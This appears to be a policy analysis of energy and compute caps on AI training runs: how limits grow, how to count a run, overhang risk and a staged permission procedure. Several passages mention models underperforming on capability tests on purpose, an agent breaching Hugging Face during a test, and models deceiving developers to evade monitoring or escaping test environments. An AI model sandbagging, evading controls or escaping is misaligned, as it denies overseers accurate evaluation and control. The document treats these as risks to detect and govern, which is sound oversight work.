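At the time, the largest training runs were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or just over threefold. Under the formula, GPT-4, estimated at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, could not have been trained until March 2029. The formula starts from 1 January 2022 regardless of when governments adopt it, so nobody can get a looser limit by prolonging the negotiations. The proposal does not specify how to enforce the limit, and offers the number as a shared target, like the 2°C goal for global warming.

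The proposed way of counting operations also covers better algorithms. If a major innovation lets developers reach the same test score with a third of the operations, each operation in a run that uses it counts three times. The limit's 58% annual growth therefore applies to actual operations only if the regulator ignores algorithmic gains. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and the regulator counted all of that gain, the limit on actual operations would have to fall by 47% a year, because 1.58 ÷ 3 is 0.53.

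### The limits in gigawatt-hours

The table converts each limit to energy using the H100 rate given earlier, about 10^24 operations per GWh, so the figures are approximate and would be lower for newer chips.

| Proposal | What happens at the line | FLOP | Energy on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft | Safeguards required | 10^21 | 0.001 GWh |
| MIRI | Approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 0.01 GWh |
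| MIRI | Ban on further post-training | 10^23 | 0.1 GWh |
| MIRI and treaty draft | Ban on training | 10^24 | 1 GWh |
| Growth limit in 2026 | Ban on training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7 GWh |
| Aguirre | Registration | 10^25 | 10 GWh |
| Growth limit in 2030 | Ban on training | 4 × 10^25 | 40 GWh |
| Aguirre | Ban on training | 10^27 | 1,000 GWh |

The example rule would require permission for runs above 100 GWh, which is a hundred times the threshold of MIRI's ban and a tenth of Aguirre's. MIRI's ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which used roughly 4 GWh. The growth limit would allow a run of that size in 2026, but it would delay one the size of Llama 3.1 405B until about 2030 and one the size of Grok 4 until 2035.

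Aguirre's cap is the only one that would have allowed Grok 4, which used about half the permitted compute by Epoch AI's estimate. If the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they exceeded the cap of 10^27 FLOP in early 2026. However, not every leading developer needs a run that large. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5, released about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute.

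Electricity is a poor measure for enforcing the lowest limits. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 24 kilowatts and would use 0.01 GWh in 17 days, too little to be noticeable in a data centre's total electricity use. A regulator enforcing MIRI's lower limit would need to know where the chips are, and the draft agreement relies on tracking them.

### Limiting a company's share of compute

A company can obey a limit on each training run and still use most of its compute to make AI more capable. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, proposes limiting that share instead. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for experiments and training aimed at new capabilities.

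Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. Publication makes this less necessary, because a company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors inside the company would check how much compute goes to each use. The group also wants companies to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because either would let them use the compute for serving customers to advance their research. It suggests starting with a safety share of around 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

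The AI Futures Project offers three other options. One is a temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute for customers. Another would bar companies from using models less than about nine months old to automate AI research. The third, which the group considers best if done well, is a limit on the risk each company creates. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional version of the compute shift, in which companies would move resources from automated AI research to customer use or safety only after that research crossed a set risk threshold.

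The AI Futures Project models the 70% and 25% minimums as starting once AI can fully automate software engineering, and assumes that safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In the model, progress slows, but companies gain most of the extra time while their systems are still relatively weak. The group sees this as a drawback because it expects the danger to be greatest later, when extra time would also be more useful. Compared with the minimums, the nine-month rule allows faster progress early on and slows it more at high capability levels.

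Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts numbers on a similar rule. He models the period between AI that automates all coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Following the AI Futures Project's example, he takes this to last 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and half of it normally goes to capabilities research. If a rule cuts that share to x percent, his equations give:

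months = 12 × log2(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ x))

The square root reflects Gan's assumption that research runs only twice as fast with four times the compute. A share of 7.7% stretches the period to 30 months, but Gan chose that share to produce exactly a year's delay, so the 30 months is an input to his comparison of rules, not a forecast. With a share of 10%, which is the AI Futures Project's 5% plus its allowance for spillover, the formula gives about 28 months, so cutting capabilities compute to a fifth adds about ten months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that US companies that gave up much of their compute would lose less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

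Gan finds that the benefit depends heavily on what safety research achieves. Across ten versions of his model, the minimum shares reduce the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points from a starting figure of 75%, which he takes from the AI Futures Project's example. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the chance by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer running dangerous systems with no better protection. The starting figure is a judgment, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

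A share limit also allows very large runs. A company with one gigawatt of AI data centres at full power uses 8,760 GWh a year, so a 5% limit would allow it 438 GWh. That is enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, which took about 310 GWh, and still have electricity left for experiments. The permitted amount would grow as the company built more data centres. A regulator that wanted to examine each very large run would still need a limit per run.

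### The risk of a jump when the cap ends

Critics worry that the end of a cap could bring a sudden jump in the size of training runs. While the cap holds, companies may keep installing chips, and the chips keep improving. Once it ends, a developer could put all this unused capacity, which researchers call an overhang, into a single run and skip the intermediate sizes, where people might have noticed problems. The AI Futures Project raises the same concern about international agreements, which could last long enough to leave a great deal of compute unused.

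Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP for three years, while companies keep expanding as if there were no limit. If the largest possible run grows 4.2-fold a year, it would be 74 times the permitted size when the cap ended. A fixed energy cap would lead to a smaller jump, about 27-fold, because chips that become 40% more efficient each year would let developers train with 2.7 times as much compute on the same electricity by the end of the third year.

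Both figures assume that the cap does not discourage investment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth in large runs must come from other changes, chiefly higher spending. The overhang would shrink if companies bought fewer chips because they could not train larger models, but not if they bought just as many to serve customers, since developers can use many of the same chips for training.

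Better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same cap, and they increase the jump in capability when the cap is lifted. A cap would slow algorithmic progress only if that progress required large amounts of compute.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, then estimated the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or with only eight H100 GPUs. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

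Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, but researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The compute used for the more demanding innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if that growth continued. A strict cap might then slow algorithmic progress more than it would have in the past. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on experimental compute, but this is a simplifying assumption and does not contradict Barnett's count.

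Those studies concern limits on the total compute available to researchers. An energy cap on each run would be much weaker, because a developer could run any number of small experiments below it. MIRI's agreement deals with this by restricting both training and research into more efficient algorithms.

In Gan's model, a company that pauses for 12 months at the start of the 18-month period resumes with four times as much compute and finishes in month 23, only about five months late. Gan assumes that each advance carries a fixed risk however fast the company makes it, and that running a model adds risk for as long as it is in use. On those assumptions, an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises that chance.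 But if hurried advances are disproportionately dangerous, as critics of caps fear, catching up could cancel the benefit of even an early pause.

### Whether a rising limit avoids the jump

One reply is to raise the limit slowly, so that developers are never suddenly released from it. The limit of 58% growth a year lets training runs grow about fourfold in three years. If companies would otherwise have expanded their runs 4.2-fold a year, a developer could still make a run about 19 times the permitted size on the day the limit ended. That is much less than the 74 times possible under a fixed compute cap, but only somewhat less than the 27 times possible under a fixed energy cap.

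As chips improve, a fixed energy cap works like a compute limit that grows by about 40% a year. To match the 58% annual growth path, a regulator would need to raise the cap by only 13% a year, from about 7 GWh in 2026 to roughly 11 GWh in 2030.

A rising limit would prevent an overhang entirely only if the capacity available for a single run grew no faster than the limit. That could happen if companies mainly replaced old chips and added few new ones, because the limit's yearly growth of 58% is slightly above even EPRI's higher assumption for yearly gains in chip efficiency. While companies keep building larger data centres, the gap between capacity and the limit widens every year.

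The rising limit also does little to restrict gains from better algorithms unless the regulator takes those gains into account. If compute per run grows by 58% a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the combined yearly gain equals a 4.7-fold increase in compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the top of that range, the combined gain would equal a 95-fold increase in compute, and the choice between a fixed and a rising limit would hardly matter.

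Ending a pause gradually deals with the stored hardware more directly. In Gan's model, a company that has paused for a year can follow its original schedule, one year late, by putting an eighth of its compute into capabilities research instead of half. A regulator could limit the company to that share, then raise the limit in stages to prevent a burst of progress when the pause ends. The same approach would work for an energy cap, with the limit on each run rising in published steps.

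Staged release only works if the regulator still has authority when the cap ends. A legislature could repeal the law, and the treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil would let a country leave with six months' notice. For international agreements, the AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's AI computing capacity, so that neither could gain from the agreement's collapse.

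The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either government would accept this. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to recognise a dangerous AI project. A country that depended less on AI chips might also destroy its rival's AI capacity to gain an ordinary strategic advantage. One of the proposal's authors replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest better rules for settling disputes.

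## What would count as one training run?

A limit on each training run, whether fixed or rising, is easy to evade unless the law clearly defines where a run begins and ends. Building a modern model involves trial runs, a long first phase of training, several rounds of post-training, and often other models that produce data or score answers. If the law let developers decide what counts as one run, a developer could describe a 150 GWh project as two 75 GWh runs and never ask for permission.

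### Three ways of counting

No known rules draw this boundary in kilowatt-hours, but several draw it for compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the final model, unless the rule specifically excludes it. Under the study's test for doubtful techniques, computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs specific to that model, which depend on the state the model has reached. The study includes computation by default because regulators cannot list techniques that nobody has invented yet.

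To limit paperwork, the study proposes letting developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the run's total energy. Under the example rule, a run of almost 125 GWh could then count as 100 GWh, unless the regulator asked about the omitted energy.

Aguirre's rules in *Keep the Future Human* include much more computation. He counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation. If another model supplied some of the input, he also counts the computation behind that model, and keeps tracing backwards until he reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input.

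The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fall between the two. They tell developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, then list exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

| Does it count? | Joint Research Centre study | Aguirre | Commission |
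|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | No | No, if a person rejected them | No, if only people learned from them |
| Further training of an older model | Yes | Yes | Yes for the same developer; special rule for others |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the training of scoring models |
| Generated data | No, if reusable | Yes, plus the generator's training | Yes, unless the data are public |
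| Training of a distillation teacher | No | Yes | No |
| Merged models | Yes, with any shared base once | Yes | Yes |

### The doubtful cases

All three sets of rules exclude failed and exploratory runs because these mainly teach researchers something. That reasoning is weaker when software selects the models. If a program trains fifty small models and automatically builds on the best one, no person has rejected the other forty-nine, and neither Aguirre's exemption nor the European Commission's clearly applies.

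An energy cap would also need a narrower exemption. A developer that scraps a model after a 110 GWh run has still created that model, and nobody could have known in advance that the run would fail. The run should therefore need its own permission, even if its electricity doesn't count towards the next model. Nor could the cap refer to the "final deployed model", as the Joint Research Centre study does, because a developer might never release its most capable system.

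Continued training raises the question of when an old model becomes a new one. The European Commission treats everything the same developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on one model, even after release. Under that approach, a model that used 60 GWh in its initial training and 15 GWh a year in updates would pass the 100 GWh threshold in its third year of updates.

A different company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission expects this only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*. If an energy cap used the same fraction, a company could take a published 90 GWh model, add 29 GWh of training, and own a 119 GWh model without anyone having needed permission. Aguirre's method would add the two amounts, but the second company may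 not know how much electricity the first used. MIRI's separate limit on post-training avoids this problem because it applies only to the new work.

The attempts a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning are technically inference, so a developer might argue that they aren't training. The Joint Research Centre study counts them because they depend on the model's current state. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would have left out 99.8% of the computation.

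The rules differ most on whether to count the compute used to generate data. The European Commission counts it, including compute spent on rejected samples, so a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100. The Joint Research Centre study would exclude the compute for data that could train other models, because it is hard to tell where a data set came from or how much compute went into it. One data set it describes drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute. The study also warns against treating companies that make their own data differently from those that buy it, but it acknowledges that the AI Act's explanatory text lists data generation among the activities to count.

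The Commission exempts publicly accessible generated data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. A developer could therefore get around the rule by publishing its generated data to lower its total, though its rivals could then use the data too.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher that took 400 GWh to train helps to produce a student that takes 5 GWh. The European Commission and the Joint Research Centre study both leave out the teacher's training, so the student would not even require notice unless producing the teacher's outputs took another 5 GWh and that energy counted toward the student's total. Aguirre would count the teacher's training too, which would put the student at more than 405 GWh. His method reflects where the student's abilities came from, but under it every student of that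 teacher would need permission, including weak ones built for narrow tasks.

Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters. The Joint Research Centre study would count a shared base once and then add the separate training of each branch. Three branches that each add 15 GWh to a 60 GWh base would count as 105 GWh once merged, although no branch exceeds 75 GWh including the base. When a developer uses existing models as parts of a larger network, the study recommends counting only the largest part, but notes that developers could exploit this to hide compute. A network assembled from ten 90 GWh models would then count as 90 GWh, whereas the European Commission would include the training behind all ten.

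A run spread over several sites is simpler in principle, because all three methods count by model. If four sites each use 30 GWh to train the same parameters, the run totals 120 GWh. Attributing electricity to a run is harder. According to the Joint Research Centre study, monitoring tools cannot separate the usage of two processes running on the same chip at once, so a developer might need separate machines for the work that counts. An electricity meter also includes computation that the European Commission leaves out, such as repeating calculations to save memory. An energy rule would have to count that electricity or subtract an estimate of it.

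### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer uses 70 GWh for a model's first phase, 25 GWh for reinforcement learning, and 20 GWh to generate training data with another model. The data could also be used to train other models.

| Counting rule | Total | Under the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 70 GWh | Notice |
| Joint Research Centre study | 95 GWh | Notice |
| Commission, with public data | 95 GWh | Notice |
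| Commission, with private data | 115 GWh | Permission |
| Aguirre | 115 GWh plus the generator's training | Permission |

The physical work is the same in every row. If training the generator took 50 GWh, Aguirre's total would be 165 GWh, more than twice the lowest figure.

The 20 GWh in dispute is also smaller than the error the European Commission accepts in compute estimates, which is 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reported 95 GWh, the same margin would allow a true value between about 67 and 124 GWh. Metering could narrow that range after training, but the developer needs to know before training whether it must apply.

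If the developer generates the data first, its total under the Commission's method is 90 GWh when the first phase ends and passes 100 GWh partway through reinforcement learning, when a powerful base model already exists. A permission rule would therefore have to use the planned total for the whole project. The Commission already asks developers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. Under an energy cap, a developer that later decided to extend its reinforcement learning would have to apply before exceeding 100 GWh.

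Data generation should count when the developer does it, or pays someone to do it, for a particular model. Otherwise developers could keep work out of the regulated total by having another model do it. This rule would still favour companies that buy ready-made data, as the Joint Research Centre study warns, but that seems a smaller problem than leaving out a growing part of the training process.

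### Does training compute still predict capability?

Even a precise definition would be of little use if training compute no longer indicated what a model could do. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a working draft from January, that rules based on pre-training scale were already becoming less effective. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs and were turning to reasoning models, which use more computation to work through a problem before they answer. Caputo also points to a limited supply of text. One estimate puts the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using around 15 trillion.

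The Joint Research Centre study also concludes that the link has weakened. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, and the study finds the resulting improvement disproportionately large, though it notes that this is a single example. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which extra training raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as the original training. As further evidence, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with far less training compute.

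These findings are a bigger problem for a limit on pre-training than for one on cumulative training, because reinforcement learning uses compute that a cumulative rule counts. Caputo doubted that the AI Act's phrase on cumulative compute would cover the new sources of capability unless regulators stretched it quite far. Six months later, the European Commission stretched it partway in guidelines that included post-training and private generated data.

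Improvements that use very little energy are harder to capture under any definition. For Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, the Joint Research Centre study estimates that training on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 500 kilowatt-hours at the H100 rate used earlier. The average test score rose modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but a regulator could not detect this training from electricity figures. The study acknowledges that thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them substantially by such methods.

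A training cap does not cover longer reasoning at inference. The study places this outside the scope of thresholds aimed at model developers, unless they use the same methods during training. That keeps the rule simple, but the regulator's figure for the model won't show how much more it can do when a user pays for longer reasoning.

The main defense of compute limits is that nothing better is available before training, when there is no model to test. MIRI relies on them for that reason, but accepts that the effects of extra compute in post-training and at inference are uncertain. Even once a model exists, its developer may have trained it to do badly on capability tests.

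Supporters can also argue that methods that use little energy work only on a model that has had enough pre-training. The Joint Research Centre study cites research suggesting that reasoning across a range of tests improves markedly at about 1.6 billion parameters. This gives little support to a threshold of 100 GWh, because two models of about that size in the European Commission's guidelines took 1.6 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^23 operations to train, or less than 0.4 GWh each on H100s.

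The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Compute for leading language models was still growing fast in Epoch AI's November update, so developers evidently still find large training runs worth paying for, which suggests that scale still helps. But the growth rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, or how well compute predicts a particular model's abilities.

On this evidence, an energy limit can identify many of the models likely to be among the strongest, but a run below the limit is not necessarily safe. The European Commission explains that the AI Act lets it designate a model below the compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A regulator enforcing an energy cap would need a similar power to deal with surprises, although it could use that power only once there was a model to test.

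### Counting by model, company or year

Counting energy per model ties the limit most closely to what might be dangerous. It also stops a developer from avoiding the limit by splitting one model's training into several runs, provided the total includes all the energy spent training the model's parameters, from the first phase through every update and merger. But someone has to decide which work belongs to which model, and developers have a reason to assign shared work to the model furthest below its limit.

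A company-wide total would avoid most of those decisions. The twenty 9 GWh runs that went unnoticed in the earlier example would count together, and failed runs would count regardless of who had learned from them. Much of the necessary information would be available if operators of AI hardware reported all the computation it performs, as Aguirre proposes. The company would still have to separate training from serving customers, and the law would have to count subsidiaries and contractors as part of the company so that a developer could not avoid the limit by creating a new company for each model.

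A company-wide limit would also need to be much higher than a per-run limit. In Epoch AI's figures, final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute. If they take a similar share of electricity, a company that uses 100 GWh a year on final runs uses more than 400 GWh on research and development in total. A company-wide limit of 100 GWh would restrict that company even if every model it made were small, but would allow a new company to use 99 GWh on a single model without permission.

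An annual limit works poorly on its own. A cluster that draws 10 megawatts uses 87.6 GWh a year, so it could run indefinitely without exceeding 100 GWh in any twelve months. After 20 months it would have used about 146 GWh to train one model. A calendar-year limit would be weaker still, because a faster run could use 90 GWh before New Year and another 90 GWh after it.

The permission requirement would work best if it applied to each model's cumulative energy use, with no annual reset. The regulator could then check developers' declarations against an annual company-wide report. If a developer declared models totalling 150 GWh but reported 600 GWh of training and research, the regulator could ask which models the other 450 GWh had helped to produce.

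## How would the limit be tied to safety standards?

Once a regulator can add up the energy that goes into a model, the law can tie safety requirements to that total in three ways. It can impose safety duties on developers who cross a set threshold, require them to get permission before crossing it, or raise a developer's allowance in steps as the developer proves stronger safeguards. Existing laws that tie safety to the size of a training run take the first approach.

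### Duties triggered by size

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. Training can continue while the Commission decides. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its machines secure.

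California's SB 53 applies to AI models above a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which would take about 100 GWh on H100s, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, says developers would have to publish security policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. The statute's text on Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

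Under both state laws, developers describe their precautions and report failures, but no official has to find the precautions adequate before training starts. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create similar duties nationally, also above 10^26 operations. After the law's first year in force, a company newly covered as a large developer would have 90 days to publish its safety framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A cluster drawing 100 megawatts uses 216 GWh in 90 days, so a newcomer's training run could be nearly over when it publishes its first framework.

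### Permission, and an allowance that rises

The federal bill closest to a permission rule sets a condition on deployment. The text of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on congress.wiki forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system commercially unless they comply with the bill's duties. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that these duties concern participation in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This condition is easier to meet than a requirement to pass the tests.

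A fuller design sets two compute thresholds for training. Above the lower threshold, government or international inspectors oversee the run, test the model for dangerous abilities at several points, and can pause the run if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can then appeal for permission to continue. A fixed share of the run's compute goes to this oversight. Above the higher threshold, training is forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board finds the safety case convincing and every country in the agreement consents.

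This design grades the precautions using standards for cybersecurity, formal verification and determinism. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. Determinism means that a computation gives exactly the same result each time it runs, so an inspector can check it by repeating it. Most of these standards did not exist when the design appeared. This is a serious gap because a developer cannot prove that it meets an unwritten requirement.

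Graded precautions would replace the example rule's single permission line with several steps. The figures and conditions in this table are only illustrative.

| Planned energy for one model | What the developer must have in place |
|---|---|
| 10–100 GWh | Notice to the regulator |
| 100–300 GWh | Protection of the model against criminal hackers; dangerous-capability tests at set points |
| 300–1,000 GWh | Protection against foreign intelligence services; inspectors throughout; a rehearsed shutdown |
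| Above 1,000 GWh | An expert board's acceptance of the safety case |

If the energy used by leading training runs keeps tripling every year, a leading developer would move up about one step a year. It would know the next requirement in advance, so it could build the safeguards before it needed them. A university planning a 120 GWh run would not need safeguards against foreign spies.

If a developer's energy limit rises in steps as it meets stricter safety standards, a regulator can assess its safeguards once and accept several runs on that basis. But secure buildings and a clean record are poor evidence of what the next model will be able to do. I would therefore use the steps to decide which developers may apply for a run of a given size, and still require permission for each run. The regulator would also have to lower the energy limits as chips became more efficient.

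### What a standard could contain

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. A low score is less informative than a high one, because the testers may have failed to bring out the ability or the developer may have trained the model to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance. They could train the model further on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumps, and have automated auditors search the developer's research for signs that it trained the model to fail.

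The security requirement protects the model's weights, or parameters. A thief could copy them before the model is released, so a standard could require outside specialists to test the developer's systems by attacking them before training begins.

Safeguards limit what people can do with a model and what it can do by itself. For a released model, they include refusals of dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse. During training and internal testing, they limit the model's internet access, which staff may use it, and which tasks those staff may give it. The FRONTIER Act's frameworks would have to cover decisions about internal use as well as release.

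Incident reports let the regulator learn from failures, but only if the definition of an incident covers the training period. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not have covered it.

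The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader and covers unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. Only the deception clause excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four triggers require no harm, and interprets loss of control to include a model breaking out of its testing environment.

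A safety case is an argument that connects these elements. The developer states a claim, such as "this run will not lead to the theft of a model that can help build a weapon", and gives evidence for each step. It might argue that the model will lack the ability, or that security and monitoring will prevent harm even if the model has it. The second argument is more useful before training because the developer can already test its security and monitoring. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may also need written plans for a run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for catching a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to a data centre.

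In September 2026, OpenAI made a statement about preparing safety cases before large reinforcement-learning runs. The right time to decide whether to permit a run's energy use is also before it starts. But if a company both writes and approves its own safety case, nobody outside the company can refuse the run.

Who writes the standard matters as much as its contents. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for binding government standards because technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checking of AI, objects to writing detailed rules into law because the technology moves too fast. It prefers licensed verifiers that compete to develop better methods, all working towards one public standard.

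The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements and review them every year, and developers would write their frameworks within those requirements. For the largest companies, licensed verifiers would judge whether precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test would be hard to use for an energy permission, because both the benefits and the risk are guesses before training, and a developer could justify a riskier run by forecasting larger benefits. A list of required safeguards would give the regulator a firmer basis for its decision.

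### One application for 240 GWh

Suppose a developer plans to use 240 GWh on one model under the example rule, with 160 GWh for the first phase and 80 GWh for reinforcement learning. Its cluster draws 100 megawatts, or 2.4 GWh a day, so the project would take 100 days. On H100s, it would involve about 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The procedure below is illustrative and borrows from the proposals above.

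The developer applies for permission before the first phase because its planned total exceeds 100 GWh. It gives the size of the model, the amount of data, the chips and the expected energy use. It also predicts the model's score on each dangerous-capability test, with a range, and says which safeguards it will have ready if the score reaches the top of that range. The permission limits the run to both 240 GWh and 2.4 × 10^26 operations, so the developer cannot use more efficient chips to train a much larger model.

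To provide evidence about the full run, the developer trains pilot models with 0.24, 2.4 and 24 GWh, using the methods planned for that run. Together they take about 27 GWh, or 11% of the main project's energy, and the largest requires its own notice. Before training the 24 GWh model, the developer uses the two smaller ones to predict its scores and files the predictions with the regulator. If the predictions are badly wrong, the regulator has reason to distrust the forecast for the full 240 GWh run.

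The regulator approves the first 160 GWh and holds back the rest. The developer must pass a security test before training starts, keep the model off the open internet, and name the staff who can stop the run. It must also reserve compute for testing. If the reserve were 2% of the project's energy, testers would have 4.8 GWh.

The developer tests checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, at 50, 100 and 160 GWh. The run reaches these points on about days 21, 42 and 67. If a round of tests takes a week and training continues meanwhile, the run uses another 17 GWh before the results arrive. A one-gigawatt cluster would use 168 GWh in that week, more than the whole first phase, so its developer would have to pause training at each checkpoint for the tests to be useful.

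After the first phase, the developer submits a second safety case for the reinforcement learning, based on tests of the model just trained. If the regulator accepts it, the developer can use the remaining 80 GWh, with further tests at 200 and 240 GWh. The first copy is due on about day 83 of training. This second decision matters because reinforcement learning can improve a model more than its share of the compute would suggest.

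The permission lists in advance the grounds for stopping a training run. These could include a test score above the forecast range, theft of the weights, loss of control, or evidence that the model has deceived its developer to evade monitoring. If any of these occurs, the developer stops training, locks away the saved copies of the model and stops using them internally. It can still use the chips for other work, such as serving customers with older models.

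The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders offer a model for the appeal stage. According to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington.

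A 45-day stop would delay 108 GWh of training on this cluster, so a mistaken order would be expensive. It seems fair to make the regulator justify stopping a run it has approved. A developer asking for the second 80 GWh, however, should have to show that it meets the standard, because the rule allows the extra energy only to developers who do. The regulator would need deadlines for its decisions, or it could refuse applications by not answering them.

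### Judging a model before it exists

The first decision is the weak point in this procedure, because the regulator must approve 160 GWh of training before it can examine the resulting model. The closest evidence comes from a pilot that used less than a sixth of that energy, and a smaller run can miss abilities that emerge suddenly with scale. For example, GPT-3's arithmetic improved suddenly, and a pilot with a tenth of the compute at which that improvement began would have given little warning of it.

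Sudden jumps may come partly from all-or-nothing scoring. If so, tests that give credit for partial success should show an ability developing in the pilots. A test of hacking, for example, could record how many stages of an attack the model completes instead of only whether the attack succeeds. But testers can do this only for abilities they have thought of, and a new training method could make the full run depart from the trend in the pilots.

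Staged approval reduces how far the regulator has to extrapolate. At the end of the first phase, the regulator has a model trained with 160 GWh and must predict what it will be like at 240 GWh, 1.5 times the energy. Predicting a 240 GWh model from the largest pilot would mean extrapolating tenfold. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the extrapolation further. Testing after every 10% increase in cumulative energy between 100 and 240 GWh would take about nine rounds, and on the 100-megawatt cluster the first rounds would be only four days apart. Automated tests could keep up with that schedule, but slow studies with human experts could not.

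Tests of checkpoints can also understate what a model can do. A model partway through its first phase of training has not learned to follow instructions well, and developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run, which improves performance. Testers would therefore need to give each checkpoint some extra training before testing it. Even then, improvements made after training, using little compute, could make the results outdated.

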